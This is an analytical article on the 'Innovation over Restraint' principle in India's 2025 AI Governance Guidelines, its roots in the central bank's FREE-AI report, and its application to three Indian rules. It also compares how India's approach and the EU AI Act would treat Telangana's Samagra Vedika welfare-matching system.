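# The "Innovation over Restraint" principle in India's AI Governance Guidelines

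## What the principle says and where it came from

"Innovation over Restraint" is the third of seven guiding principles in the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, a policy document that Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) drafted for India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The ministry released it on 5 November 2025. The guidelines call each principle a sutra, a Sanskrit word for a short rule or aphorism. The first two are Trust is the Foundation and People First. After the third come Fairness and Equity, Accountability, and Understandable by Design, and the list ends with Safety, Resilience and Sustainability.

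The sutras make up Part 1 of the Guidelines. Part 2 contains recommendations on infrastructure, capacity building, regulation, risk mitigation, accountability and institutions. Part 3 is an action plan, and Part 4 gives practical advice to companies and regulators. None of it is legally binding. Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal who sat on the drafting committee, stressed this a week after the launch in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* (Matthan, 2025). He described the text as the committee's recommendations, which the government would review and carry out as it thought fit.

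### The wording

In the third sutra, a single short paragraph, the committee calls AI-led innovation a pathway to national goals such as development and global competitiveness, and infers that governance frameworks "should actively encourage adoption". It then asks innovators to act responsibly and aim to "maximise overall benefit while reducing potential harm". It ends with the key sentence, "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint." The government's summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), has the same paragraph word for word.

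The sutra's opening words make it a tie-breaker. Suppose a health regulator is deciding what to do about software that reads chest X-rays. It can let hospitals use the software now, with a doctor checking each result, or hold it back for another year of trials. If the two options are equal on safety, fairness, accountability and everything else that matters, the sutra favours use now. If one option is clearly safer, the sutra does not settle the choice. The other six sutras are presumably among the things that have to be equal. The committee calls one of them, trust, the "foundational principle" for all AI development and deployment in India.

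Read literally, then, the sentence decides very few cases. Restraint usually reduces some risk but gives up some benefit, so real options are seldom equal. Where restraint does not reduce risk at all, regulators can reject it without a principle. The sentence starts to matter when regulators leave something out of the comparison, most obviously harm that nobody has yet proved. A regulator who counts only proven harms will judge the options equal far more often, and each time the principle will favour deployment.

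The word "responsible" limits which innovation the sutra favours when other things are equal. A company that releases a product without testing it cannot claim the sutra's support, at least on any ordinary meaning of the word. The Guidelines come closest to defining "responsible innovation" in the clause about maximising benefit and reducing harm, but that clause concerns innovators' aims, which are easier to state than to check. The Guidelines do not define "cautionary restraint", which could cover a ban, a licence requirement, a delay for further tests, or a company's own decision to hold a product back. Neither term is among the glossary's 28 entries.

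Officials have sometimes left out the principle's qualifications. The Press Information Bureau's 2026 summary lists among its key takeaways that the framework "prioritises innovation over restraint", with no mention of other things being equal. By contrast, the bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reports that at the launch Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, gave "Do No Harm", which is not the name of any sutra, as the principle that defines the spirit of the framework.

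### The precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, a much older idea familiar from environmental policy, a lack of full proof of harm is no reason to delay protective measures. A regulator who followed it would keep the X-ray software out of hospitals while serious doubts about its error rate remained, even if it had not yet harmed any patient.

The phrase "cautionary restraint" sounds like a description of this, and critics have read it that way. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, argues in The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights* (2025) that the sutra creates "a presumption in favour of deployment" whenever regulators face uncertainty or competing interests. It contrasts the European Union's precautionary model, in which the law restricts or bans the riskiest systems in advance, with "permissionless innovation", in which companies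 deploy first and the authorities correct afterwards. The group places India in the second camp and fears that people who depend on the state for essential services will become test subjects. In *What it will take for India's new AI governance guidelines to work*, Malhotra (2025) credits the drafters for their commitments to trust, fairness and safety, but warns that innovation over restraint risks a "hollowing out".

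The wording of the sutra alone does not support the foundation's reading. The precautionary principle applies when evidence of harm is incomplete, while a tie-breaker applies when two options are equally good. A regulator could follow both by counting a plausible but unproven harm as a real difference between the options. The drafters reason similarly when they call for a review of India's law against prenatal sex selection. They do so because people could misuse AI models that analyse radiology images to find out the sex of a foetus, though they cite no case of this happening.

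The rest of the document gives the critics a better argument. The committee wants an Indian framework for assessing AI risk, based on "empirical evidence of harm", and it relies mostly on voluntary measures: codes of practice, technical standards and self-certifications that no authority can enforce. A regulator who followed this approach would probably give little weight to unproven harms, and the sutra would then work much as the foundation says.

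### The central bank's version

The drafters took the sutras from the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank. In December 2024 the bank announced an eight-member committee on AI in finance, led by Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay. The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), published on 13 August, contains all seven sutras in the same order and under the same names. FREE-AI stands for Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence. The committee points to the literal meaning of "sutra", "thread", because it wanted financial firms to weave the principles through the whole life of an AI system.

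The key sentence is identical in the two documents, but the surrounding text differs. The FREE-AI report supports actively encouraging responsible innovation, provided that it is "aligned with societal values" and aims at more benefit and less harm. MeitY's version says that governance frameworks should actively encourage adoption, and calls for responsibility in a separate sentence that begins "That said". It omits the phrase about societal values and begins with national goals, which the bank's committee did not mention in its third sutra. These small edits shift the emphasis from responsible innovation to the spread of the technology.

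The change of setting probably matters more. The bank's committee wrote for lenders and other financial companies, which already answer to a supervisor that can penalise them. It had also found that much of the restraint came from the companies themselves. In a survey of 76 institutions, 67% were exploring at least one use of generative AI, but most of the projects were experimental, and managers were reluctant to offer such tools to customers because of sensitive data, bias and outputs they could not explain. 85% of respondents also saw a need for a regulatory framework. In that setting, "innovation over restraint" can be read as encouragement to hesitant firms that are already supervised. MeitY's committee applied the same sentence to every sector, in a country where, by its own account, regulatory capacity is limited and no single regulator is responsible for emerging technologies.

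Four people sat on both committees. Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, was a member of the bank's committee and chaired MeitY's. The others were Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank; Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official; and Matthan. The committees' work also overlapped, since MeitY set up its drafting committee in July 2025, a month before the bank's committee published.

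Matthan's newspaper columns show what at least one of the four wanted. In January 2025, MeitY published an earlier draft on AI governance for public comment. In *The Report on AI Regulation* (2025), Matthan welcomed most of its recommendations, including the finding that India needed no special AI law, but objected that its reasoning leaned too heavily on principles from the rich countries of the Global North. He argued that those countries already have well-functioning societies and can forgo some of AI's benefits when the risk looks too high, whereas India has people whom earlier progress never reached. If AI is the only quick way to reach them, he argued, India should use it even at a risk that richer countries would refuse. In *Free-AI* (2025), published in August, he presented the central bank's framework as a departure from the usual approach because it did not concentrate solely on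 risk.

Matthan's argument is serious because delay also harms people, though they are harder to count than those harmed by a faulty product. But it goes further than the third sutra, because he was prepared to accept more risk in exchange for more benefit. The sutra applies only to choices with "all other things being equal", so defending that trade requires a separate argument.

MeitY's committee did not go as far as the bank on one point. The FREE-AI report asks supervisors to tolerate a company's first AI failure. It argues that AI systems are probabilistic and that punishing every error would push developers to constrain their systems too much. To qualify, the company must already have followed safeguards such as incident reporting, independent audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and it must fix the problem. It must still compensate customers for their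 losses. Repeated breaches, gross negligence or a failure to correct known faults end the leniency. The report also suggests lighter compliance duties for small AI-based loans, for example those under 100,000 rupees, to bring first-time borrowers into the banking system.

MeitY's committee noted the request for a "tolerant" stance but did not adopt it as general policy. It left enforcement strategy to each sector's regulator, and said that the "rule of law is paramount" and that enforcement should concentrate on preventing harm "while allowing space for responsible innovation". A financial supervisor may therefore still treat a first offence leniently, but companies in other sectors cannot rely on the Guidelines for the same treatment.

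### From principle to instructions

In Part 4 the committee turns its approach into advice for regulators. When choosing which risks to act on, regulators should prioritize "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being". They should avoid compliance-heavy requirements, such as mandatory approvals and licensing conditions, "unless deemed necessary". They should also choose the most useful, relevant and "least burdensome" instrument for their objective. The options range from industry codes and technical standards through advisories to binding rules. The Press Information Bureau summary repeats all three recommendations.

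Roughly, the advice would have the regulator first check whether the X-ray software has harmed or threatens to harm patients. If so, the regulator would consider whether a code, a standard or an advisory would solve the problem. It would require approval before sale only after concluding that these lighter tools would not be enough.

The advice in Part 4 goes further than the third sutra, which only breaks ties between otherwise equal options. It applies from the start and sets a hurdle for licensing that a voluntary code does not face. The Internet Freedom Foundation's term "presumption" fairly describes this.

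However, a regulator can meet this test fairly easily. The word "threat" allows it to act before anyone has been harmed. It also judges what is necessary, and it can reject a lighter measure that would not achieve the objective. Elsewhere, the committee accepts that high-risk uses in sensitive sectors such as health and finance may need additional safeguards. A regulator could use this text to justify considerable caution or very little action.

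The government has emphasised the cautious half when questioned in parliament. In December 2025 Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, told the upper house that the framework does not permit "unrestricted deployment" of high-risk systems (Press Information Bureau, *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI*, 2025). He also said that the Guidelines do not create independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies by statute and rely on existing laws, including the Information Technology Act and the data protection act. Any legal barrier to a high-risk system would therefore come from one of those laws or from a sector's own regulator.

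The committee deliberately chose to rely on existing law, concluding that a separate AI law "is not needed given the current assessment of risks", at least "at this stage". Other passages allow for more regulation later. Regulators may make some voluntary measures mandatory as the industry matures, and the government may add rights or obligations if existing rules cannot deal with emerging risks. The action plan includes amendments to current laws in the medium term and new laws "to account for emerging risks and capabilities" in the long term. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, took the same position at the launch. Gupta's *AI regulation in India when necessary, says IT secretary; innovation current priority* quotes him as saying that "regulation is not the priority today", but also that the government "will not be found wanting" if legislation is needed.

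How soon anyone would notice such a need depends on the evidence regulators collect. To gather it, the committee proposes a national database of AI incidents, to which companies would report failures in confidence and without fear of penalties. But the action plan includes only the groundwork for the database in its short-term stage and leaves the working system to the medium term, with no dates for either. The advice to put real and present harm first already applies, so until the database exists, regulators have to follow it without the main tool the committee designed for finding out what harm AI is doing in India.

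## Three Indian rules measured against the principle

### The 2024 permission advisory

Twenty months before it released the Guidelines, MeitY tried the kind of restraint that the Guidelines tell regulators to avoid. On 1 March 2024 it sent online platforms an advisory about AI models that were "under-testing" or "unreliable". According to NDTV, offering such a model to Indian users "must be done so with the explicit permission of the Government of India". The law firm JSA's *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) lists the other demands. Platforms had to warn users that the output might be wrong and ensure that their models did not discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections. They also had to mark any output that people could misuse as a deepfake, so that it could be traced to the platform and the first creator.

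The advisory came just after a dispute over Google's chatbot Gemini. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, had said that Gemini's answer to the question "Is Modi a fascist?" directly violated the rules for online platforms and the criminal law. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, linked the advisory to this dispute. A general election was also only weeks away.

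The ministry presented its demands as a reminder of existing law. The advisory, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), begins by complaining that platforms were neglecting their duties under the IT Rules. Platforms must exercise due diligence to keep the IT Act's "safe harbour", which protects them from liability for what their users post. But Sinha found nothing in the text that gave the government power to approve AI models, and IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* notes that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law.

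Ministers soon agreed that the advisory was not binding. On 4 March Chandrasekhar added that it applied only to "significant platforms" and not to startups. But he also reminded platforms that day that they could lose the safe harbour and face criminal liability if an undertested model caused harm, and said they could protect themselves by first asking for permission. Sinha asked which law allowed the government to offer this protection, and why startups could not have it too. Company lawyers would probably have treated a voluntary request on these terms much like an order.

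Some startups still complained that the advisory "kills startups trying to build something in the field" and favoured large corporations that could afford the extra testing and the wait for approval. Investors and foreign entrepreneurs also objected, according to a TechCrunch report reposted on Slashdot as *India Drops Plan To Require Approval For AI Model Launches*.

On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) compares the two versions. The new one dropped the permission requirement and the duty to report to the ministry on compliance. Companies could now release an unreliable model once they had warned users about its output, though neither version explained what made a model "unreliable". But the new version extended to all platforms instead of only the significant ones, and to content that was unlawful under any Indian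 law, not just the IT Act and IT Rules. It also required deepfake labels to identify anyone who had altered the material as well as its creator. The ministry reportedly sent it to just eight of the largest services, including Facebook, Google and ShareChat, according to Mondaq's *AI in the Spotlight*.

That omission is the main reason the permission requirement fits the sutra badly. Without a test of reliability, a company could not know whether it needed permission, and the ministry could not show what users would gain from the delay. The burden on startups was much easier to see. If the worry was that people would believe false answers, a warning was a less burdensome way to deal with it. Part 4 of the Guidelines later recommended this sort of choice.

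A warning does less to protect third parties, such as someone a chatbot defames or voters who see its output second-hand without the label. The two options were not equal for them, so the sutra would not have determined which to choose. A narrower approval scheme with published tests might have been defensible for that reason, but the ministry did not propose one.

Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, takes the episode as evidence of the government's agility. The government did correct the mistake quickly, but well-organised companies were telling it what was wrong. People harmed by too little regulation are usually less able to get a rule changed in two weeks.

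### Labels and takedowns for synthetic content

The permission requirement disappeared, but the idea of labelling AI content eventually became law. On 22 October 2025, two weeks before it released the Guidelines, MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules on what it called synthetically generated information. It issued the final amendments on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later.

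The final text covers audio, images and video created or altered by computer that depict a person or event in a way people would probably take for genuine, such as an AI-generated video of a minister announcing a bank holiday. It exempts routine editing, such as colour correction, noise reduction or brightening a photograph, as well as good-faith work on documents and teaching materials.

Companies that offer tools for making synthetic material must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from creating unlawful kinds, including child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and forged documents. They must also ensure that lawful synthetic material carries a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier for the tool. Large social media platforms must also ask users at upload whether a post is synthetic, use technical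 means to check the answer, and label the post if it is synthetic.

The amendments also cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content from 36 hours to three. This deadline starts only when a platform receives a court order or a written, reasoned notice from the government or an authorised agency, signed by a senior official (generally a joint secretary, or for the police a deputy inspector general). People who complain about intimate images of themselves, or about someone impersonating them, have a separate route, with a deadline of two hours instead of the earlier 24. Both deadlines apply whether or not the content involves AI. A platform that fails in these duties risks losing its safe harbour, so these rules have a legal force that the 2024 advisory lacked.

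Between the draft and the final text, MeitY relaxed the rules for AI tools and tightened them for platforms. The draft would have required labels to cover at least 10% of an image or the first 10% of an audio clip. The final text requires only that labels be prominent. It also defines synthetic content more narrowly, since the draft's wording could have covered text and much harmless editing. The three-hour deadline for platforms was not in the draft, so the public could not comment on it during the consultation.

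One can reasonably argue that the amendments contradict the sutra. They are binding, and they came three months after the ministry published a document that recommends voluntary measures over binding ones. The labelling duty applies to harmless realistic videos as well as fraudulent ones. A small company that makes a video tool must build labels, metadata and filters before it has harmed anyone. A platform with three hours to assess a notice will often find it safer to delete the post than to check whether the notice is right.

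The other reading starts from the *India AI Governance Guidelines* themselves, which call for immediate action on deepfakes and treat them as a harm that is already happening. The advice to regulators to put "real and present harm" first therefore supports early action here. The rules also do not keep any model off the market. A company can release a better video generator without asking permission, as long as it labels the output and tries to block unlawful uses.

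For the labelling duty, the second reading is stronger. People are not equally safe with and without labels, so the sutra's condition is not met. The ministry also dropped the 10% requirement, which suggests that it looked for a lighter way to reach the same end. Still, the Guidelines' call for speed does not by itself show that a binding rule was necessary. The best argument for one is that people who make deepfakes to deceive will not label them voluntarily, but this argument is only partial, because a determined fraudster can use a tool whose makers ignore Indian law.

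The three-hour deadline is harder to defend using the Guidelines. It applies to unlawful posts of all kinds, including text written without AI, so a concern about deepfakes cannot justify its whole scope. The sutra also gives little reason to oppose the deadline, which mainly restrains publication and only incidentally affects the development of AI. Free expression is a stronger ground for objecting to it than innovation.

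### The telecom regulator's draft

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines on AI in telecom networks and services on 30 October 2026. Unlike the IT Rules amendments, the draft grew directly out of the Guidelines. TRAI wants to ensure the Guidelines' "consistent and responsible implementation" in its sector, according to the official statement reported in IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). Rai (2026), in *TRAI & AI*, also traces the draft to the seven sutras. In the agency's summary of the seven, the third is shortened to "innovation", with no mention of restraint.

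The proposed duties are fairly cautious. They would apply to licensed telecom companies, and to firms authorised to build or run networks, if they use AI or plan to. EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) describes the procedure. A company's board would approve an AI policy and review it at least once a financial year. The company would classify its systems as high, medium or low risk, based on their importance to the network, their financial and operational effects, and their possible effects on consumers. It would have to validate each system and assess its impact before using or modifying it, and a designated officer would have to approve each system before use. A committee under a senior executive would oversee the process. The company would stay accountable for a system's results even if it had bought the system from a vendor.

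Kumar (2026), in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*, gives examples of the risk classes. Software that manages network traffic could count as high-risk, since one wrong decision might cut off mobile service across an area. A chatbot that answers routine customer questions would probably rank lower, but it would still need the checks before deployment and the officer's approval, which apply to every system.

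None of these duties is binding yet. The comment period ended on 27 November, and the draft sets no date for a decision. Companies would have to report critical and high-severity incidents to TRAI, but according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*, the regulator has not yet said what makes an incident critical or how quickly companies must report it. The final document's legal force is also somewhat uncertain, because TRAI can make regulations and issue directions to telecom companies but has called this document neither a regulation nor a direction.

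Part 4 of the Guidelines warns regulators against mandatory approvals. TRAI's draft, like the 2024 advisory, calls for approval before use, but it leaves the decision to the company. The advisory would have made companies wait for the government, with no published criteria or deadline. A company knows its own system and loses money if it delays a good one, so needless delay is less likely under TRAI's draft. The check is also weaker, because an officer who works for the company may find it hard to refuse a product that its managers want.

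TRAI has relied more on possible harms than on harm that has already occurred. It points to biased results, models whose behaviour shifts over time, and deliberate attacks on networks. In a September speech to the telecom industry, TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, said that companies should prepare for wrong automated decisions. He asked whether staff could quickly override them and whether services would continue if the AI failed. The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reports that he also worried about fraud filters that flag legitimate customers.

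A regulator who waited for proven harm would have little reason to act on most of this. However, Part 4 also lets regulators act on serious threats, and a failed network can stop emergency calls and payments. The benefit of checking a traffic-management system is therefore clear enough that the sutra does not count against it. The case for requiring the same approval for the low-risk chatbot is weaker. TRAI has not estimated the cost of compliance, so it is hard to tell whether this is the "least burdensome" option that the Guidelines call for.

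The draft is also much more modest than TRAI's 2023 proposals. According to Legal 500, the regulator recommended an independent statutory authority for AI and legally binding obligations in every sector for high-risk uses that directly affect people. This is partly because TRAI is now writing for the companies it supervises rather than advising the government on national policy, as it was in 2023.

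Its most useful contribution may be incident reporting. Companies would have to record and investigate every AI incident, keep a separate database of complaints from customers whom AI has harmed, and report the serious cases to TRAI. This could start to provide evidence of harm before the proposed national incident database exists, though only for one sector.

### Which harms led to binding rules

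Of the three, only the IT Rules amendments are binding, and they deal with harm that people can readily see. Someone who finds a fake intimate video of herself knows she has been wronged, and usually knows which platform is showing it. The government could also use an existing legal tool, the safe harbour. The ministry had tried to use the safe harbour in 2024 as well, but could not say precisely what harm an "unreliable" model did. TRAI has strong power over telecom companies through its sector's licensing system, which may explain why it is willing to propose duties based on possible failures. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that visible harm and existing legal power over companies both make binding rules more likely.

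The amendments and TRAI's draft rely on labels, content removal, internal checks and records. Neither requires a company to seek government permission before launching an AI product. If "innovation over restraint" describes Indian practice at all, it mainly means that companies are free to launch, though the duties that follow can be strict. The three-hour deadline, for example, is a heavier burden than many licensing rules would be.

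Much of what worried the ministry in 2024 is still left to voluntary measures. Outside sectors with their own rules, no general Indian rule requires developers to test a chatbot's answers for accuracy or fairness before release. The AI Safety Institute, the government's technical body for AI, can test systems and draft standards but cannot enforce them. This leaves a gap where harm is hard to see. For example, a family that loses a benefit because of a software error may never learn that software was involved, and so has no reason to complain about it.

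## A welfare algorithm under India's approach and under the EU AI Act

Something similar happened in the southern state of Telangana, where officials use a system called Samagra Vedika to check who qualifies for welfare. It combines records from as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. The state introduced it in 2016, nine years before the Guidelines, so the third sutra did not cause the errors described here. But the case shows what India's approach and the EU AI Act would each require of such a system.

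### The Telangana case

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives. Her family was poor enough to qualify for up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40. Officials cancelled her food security card in 2016. They took no action on her renewal application for four years, then rejected it in 2021 because the family supposedly owned a car. The software had matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller who was then dying of cancer, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

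A local non-profit helped Bee trace the car's real owner. Officials accepted the match was wrong, but then told her the family's income was too high, which was also untrue. In January 2024 she was still waiting for a card, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), the text of an Al Jazeera investigation.

The technique behind the match is called entity resolution. A person's name is often spelled differently across government databases, so software that looked only for identical entries would miss many true matches. Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual steps. The software first cleans the records and discards pairs that clearly belong to different people. It then compares details such as name, address and date of birth in the remaining pairs, and uses machine learning to estimate how likely each pair is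 to refer to the same person. Finally, it groups the records it attributes to one person. If closely matched records indicate that a claimant breaks an eligibility rule, such as the ban on owning a car, Samagra Vedika tags the claimant as ineligible.

A loose standard for matching records wrongly identifies some rickshaw pullers as car owners, but a strict one lets some car owners keep the subsidy. David Nolan, an investigator at Amnesty, told Al Jazeera that governments have an incentive to choose a loose standard because they must find enough fraud to justify the system's cost.

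Formally, officials still made the decisions. They had to consult the software but could overrule it if they gave reasons and evidence. They were also supposed to verify claims physically, but Bee said nobody came to her house.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. Samagra Vedika cannot account for all of these because the food scheme began testing it only in 2016. Field checks provide better evidence of error. In April 2022, the Supreme Court ordered them for the roughly 1.9 million cards deleted since 2016. By July 2022, 491,899 families had applied. Officials had processed 205,734 of these applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5% of those processed.

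The state had said that the software linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. That figure is not directly comparable with the 7.5%, which includes mistakes of every kind and perhaps some families who had become poorer since they lost their cards. The 7.5% also leaves out wronged families who never applied. Still, more than 15,000 households were recognised as eligible only after the Supreme Court intervened.

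Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's IT department, defended the system. He said that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that several departments had found "very high levels of accuracy" in sample tests. Corruption in Indian food schemes is a real problem, and a good matching system could reduce it. But neither the state nor the developer, Posidex Technologies, has published the data needed to check the accuracy claim. The state refused to release the source code, saying the company had rights over it, and Amnesty could not complete its audit because it could not access the software.

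### What India's approach requires

The third sutra would not have settled whether to use Samagra Vedika as Telangana did. It applies when "all other things" are equal, and here they were not, because visiting a family before cancelling its card is safer than relying on the software's match alone. Bee needed the state to hold off on the cancellation until someone had visited. That would have taken some time, but the state could have kept using the software, with very little loss of innovation.

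Existing law did help some families. The judges described subsidised food as a statutory right and heard that the state had cancelled the cards without notice, a hearing or a field survey, according to The Hindu's *Supreme Court slams Telangana for ‘en masse’ cancellation*. They also said the state should have been more cautious, The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards* reports. None of this required an AI law, because a family's right to food is the same whether a clerk or a computer made the mistake. But the remedy was slow. An activist, SQ Masood, had to bring the case, the Telangana High Court refused to hear it, and the Supreme Court's order came six years after Bee lost her card.

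The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 came too late for these families and would only partly protect others like them. It requires an organisation to keep personal data accurate if it is likely to use the data to make a decision about the person, which would cover a false record of car ownership. However, the Act in many cases lets the state process data for subsidies and benefits without fresh consent, and the rights to see and correct one's data mostly apply to processing based on consent. The central government can also exempt state agencies on grounds such as security and public order. A food department has no obvious grounds for an exemption, but the police might, and Posidex first built Samagra Vedika for the Hyderabad police.

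The Guidelines also recommend that organisations give people a way to report harm and get it resolved in a reasonable time. Organisations should publish transparency reports on the risks to people in India, or share them confidentially with regulators if they contain proprietary information, and adopt voluntary measures on matters such as fairness and privacy. A grievance channel would have helped Bee if the person answering had the power to restore her card, and a transparency report might have revealed the error rate. But no authority can enforce these recommendations, and they appear in the advice to industry, which fits Posidex better than the departments that cancelled the cards.

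In his December 2025 reply to parliament, Prasada presented the Guidelines as risk-based and relied on existing laws to deal with harm. In Telangana, families got a second check because a court enforced food law. Existing law can therefore work, but in this case it helped only people who knew about the order and applied.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Suppose a European regional government used the same software. The Act imposes its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. *Annex III*, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the purposes that make a system high-risk. One is evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them. The European Commission's *Essential Services* explains that such systems can significantly affect people's livelihoods and fundamental rights.

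The Commission's examples of high-risk systems closely match Samagra Vedika. One is a tool that checks an application against external databases and then generates a decision on eligibility. Another only flags suspicious applications for a human to investigate, so Samagra Vedika would still be high-risk even though officials can overrule it.

Posidex probably could not rely on the exception for narrow procedural tasks, such as translating an application or telling a case handler the applicant's age. Matching records sounds like such a task, but Samagra Vedika then tags people as ineligible, and the exception does not cover systems that profile individuals.

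The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. As provider, Posidex would have to manage risks, control the quality of its data, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The system would also have to be appropriately accurate and keep logs. Posidex would assess its own compliance, since biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that go to outside assessors. This resembles Indian self-certification, although the Act's requirements are legally binding.

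The government department would be the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it would have to:

- assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keep the system's logs for at least six months;
- refuse to use a system that is missing from the EU's register;
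- suspend the system and tell the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk covered by the Act;
- tell people that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them.

Before first use, the department would also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires it to identify who could be harmed and how, and to plan its response to any harm, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the regulator. Under this rule, the Telangana department would have had to write down, before the first cancellation, what happens to a poor family matched with the wrong car.

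Bee would also have had a right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* grants this right when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The department would have had to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

Breaches of the provider's duties or of Article 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (smaller companies face the lower of the two). But the list of breaches in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* omits the rights assessment and the right to an explanation, so penalties for those depend on each member state's own rules. Each state also decides how far it can fine its public authorities, so a company in Posidex's position in the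 EU could face a large fine while the department that wrongly cancelled the cards paid nothing.

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that the regulation did not change the substance of Annex III. European lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs too much.

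Systems already in use before December 2027 generally fall under the rules only after a significant change in design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without one. An EU system like Samagra Vedika, introduced in 2016 and never significantly changed, could therefore run for 14 years before these duties applied.

The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a department could argue that it owes no explanation yet. In the meantime, Europeans can use the General Data Protection Regulation to see and correct the data an authority holds about them.

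### What neither approach guarantees

Neither approach sets a maximum error rate for a benefits system. A provider could comply with the EU AI Act and still sell software that sometimes confuses two men with similar names, and the trade-off between wrongly excluding families and missing fraud would remain.

An explanation might not have got Bee her rice either. She found the error herself and proved it, and officials then gave a different reason for refusing her. Article 86 entitles people to learn how an authority reached a decision, but they need welfare law or a court to reverse it. Human oversight can also fail to correct errors. Telangana's officials could already overrule the software, but they often sided with it even when families brought evidence. The EU's requirement that the staff overseeing a system have training and authority should help, but even trained officials can find it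 easier to trust the computer.

The main advantage of the EU's approach is that the department must assess the system before families lose anything. In Telangana, families had to prove afterwards that they were poor. People who would never complain or go to court probably benefit most from the EU's approach, provided that departments take the assessment seriously.

### How commentators compare India and Europe

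Indian commentators often treat Europe as the model to follow or avoid. Business Standard's editorial *Governing AI* (2025), published eight days after the Guidelines, praised India for building a "homegrown framework" instead of copying "Western models of precautionary regulation". It called the Guidelines a pragmatic way to manage risks without stifling innovation. Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*, a commentary on the earlier draft, warned that Europe's focus on harm may stifle industry in the long run. The Internet Freedom Foundation drew a similar contrast between India and Europe but thought India had made the wrong choice.

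*From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) begins with Bee's case and argues for an Indian AI law that borrows the EU's risk-based design and holds the state to the same standard as business. Pattanaik objects that almost all of India's existing measures target platforms and private companies. Most also come from a single ministry without a vote in parliament, so they are as easy to reverse as to issue.

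Pattanaik goes too far in writing that no law required an official to look again, since the Supreme Court eventually ordered officials to do so. Nolan's phrase "regulatory vacuum", in Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024), is too strong for the same reason. But Pattanaik is right that the problem is not limited to one party. Telangana's next government used Samagra Vedika again to issue new ration cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*. States including Haryana, Tamil Nadu and Karnataka have similar projects.

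India could adopt the European safeguards without adopting the whole EU AI Act. *Between Brussels and Washington, can India script its own AI destiny?*, a commentary in Bar and Bench, recommends independent audits and human oversight for AI used in welfare, policing and credit scoring, but would add these requirements to existing laws and regulate chatbots and translation tools more lightly. This approach seems sufficient for Samagra Vedika. A short rule barring departments from cancelling a benefit because of a computer match without first giving notice and making a home visit would have prevented much of the harm.

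The slogan that Europe restrains AI and India frees it also overstates Europe's restrictions. Chatbots there mostly face only a transparency duty. Even within a welfare office, the Commission leaves AI that assigns applications to case handlers outside the high-risk class. It also exempts tools that translate applications or summarise medical reports for a case handler who must check them.

India has binding rules on AI-generated content. If someone impersonated Bee in a fake video, the platform would have two hours to act on her complaint. Those rules don't cover the loss of her subsidised food, which had lasted more than seven years when Al Jazeera published its investigation.

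Europe has shown some of the same priorities. The regulation that postponed the welfare duties by 16 months also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

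## Frontier AI risk and India's move towards a law in 2026

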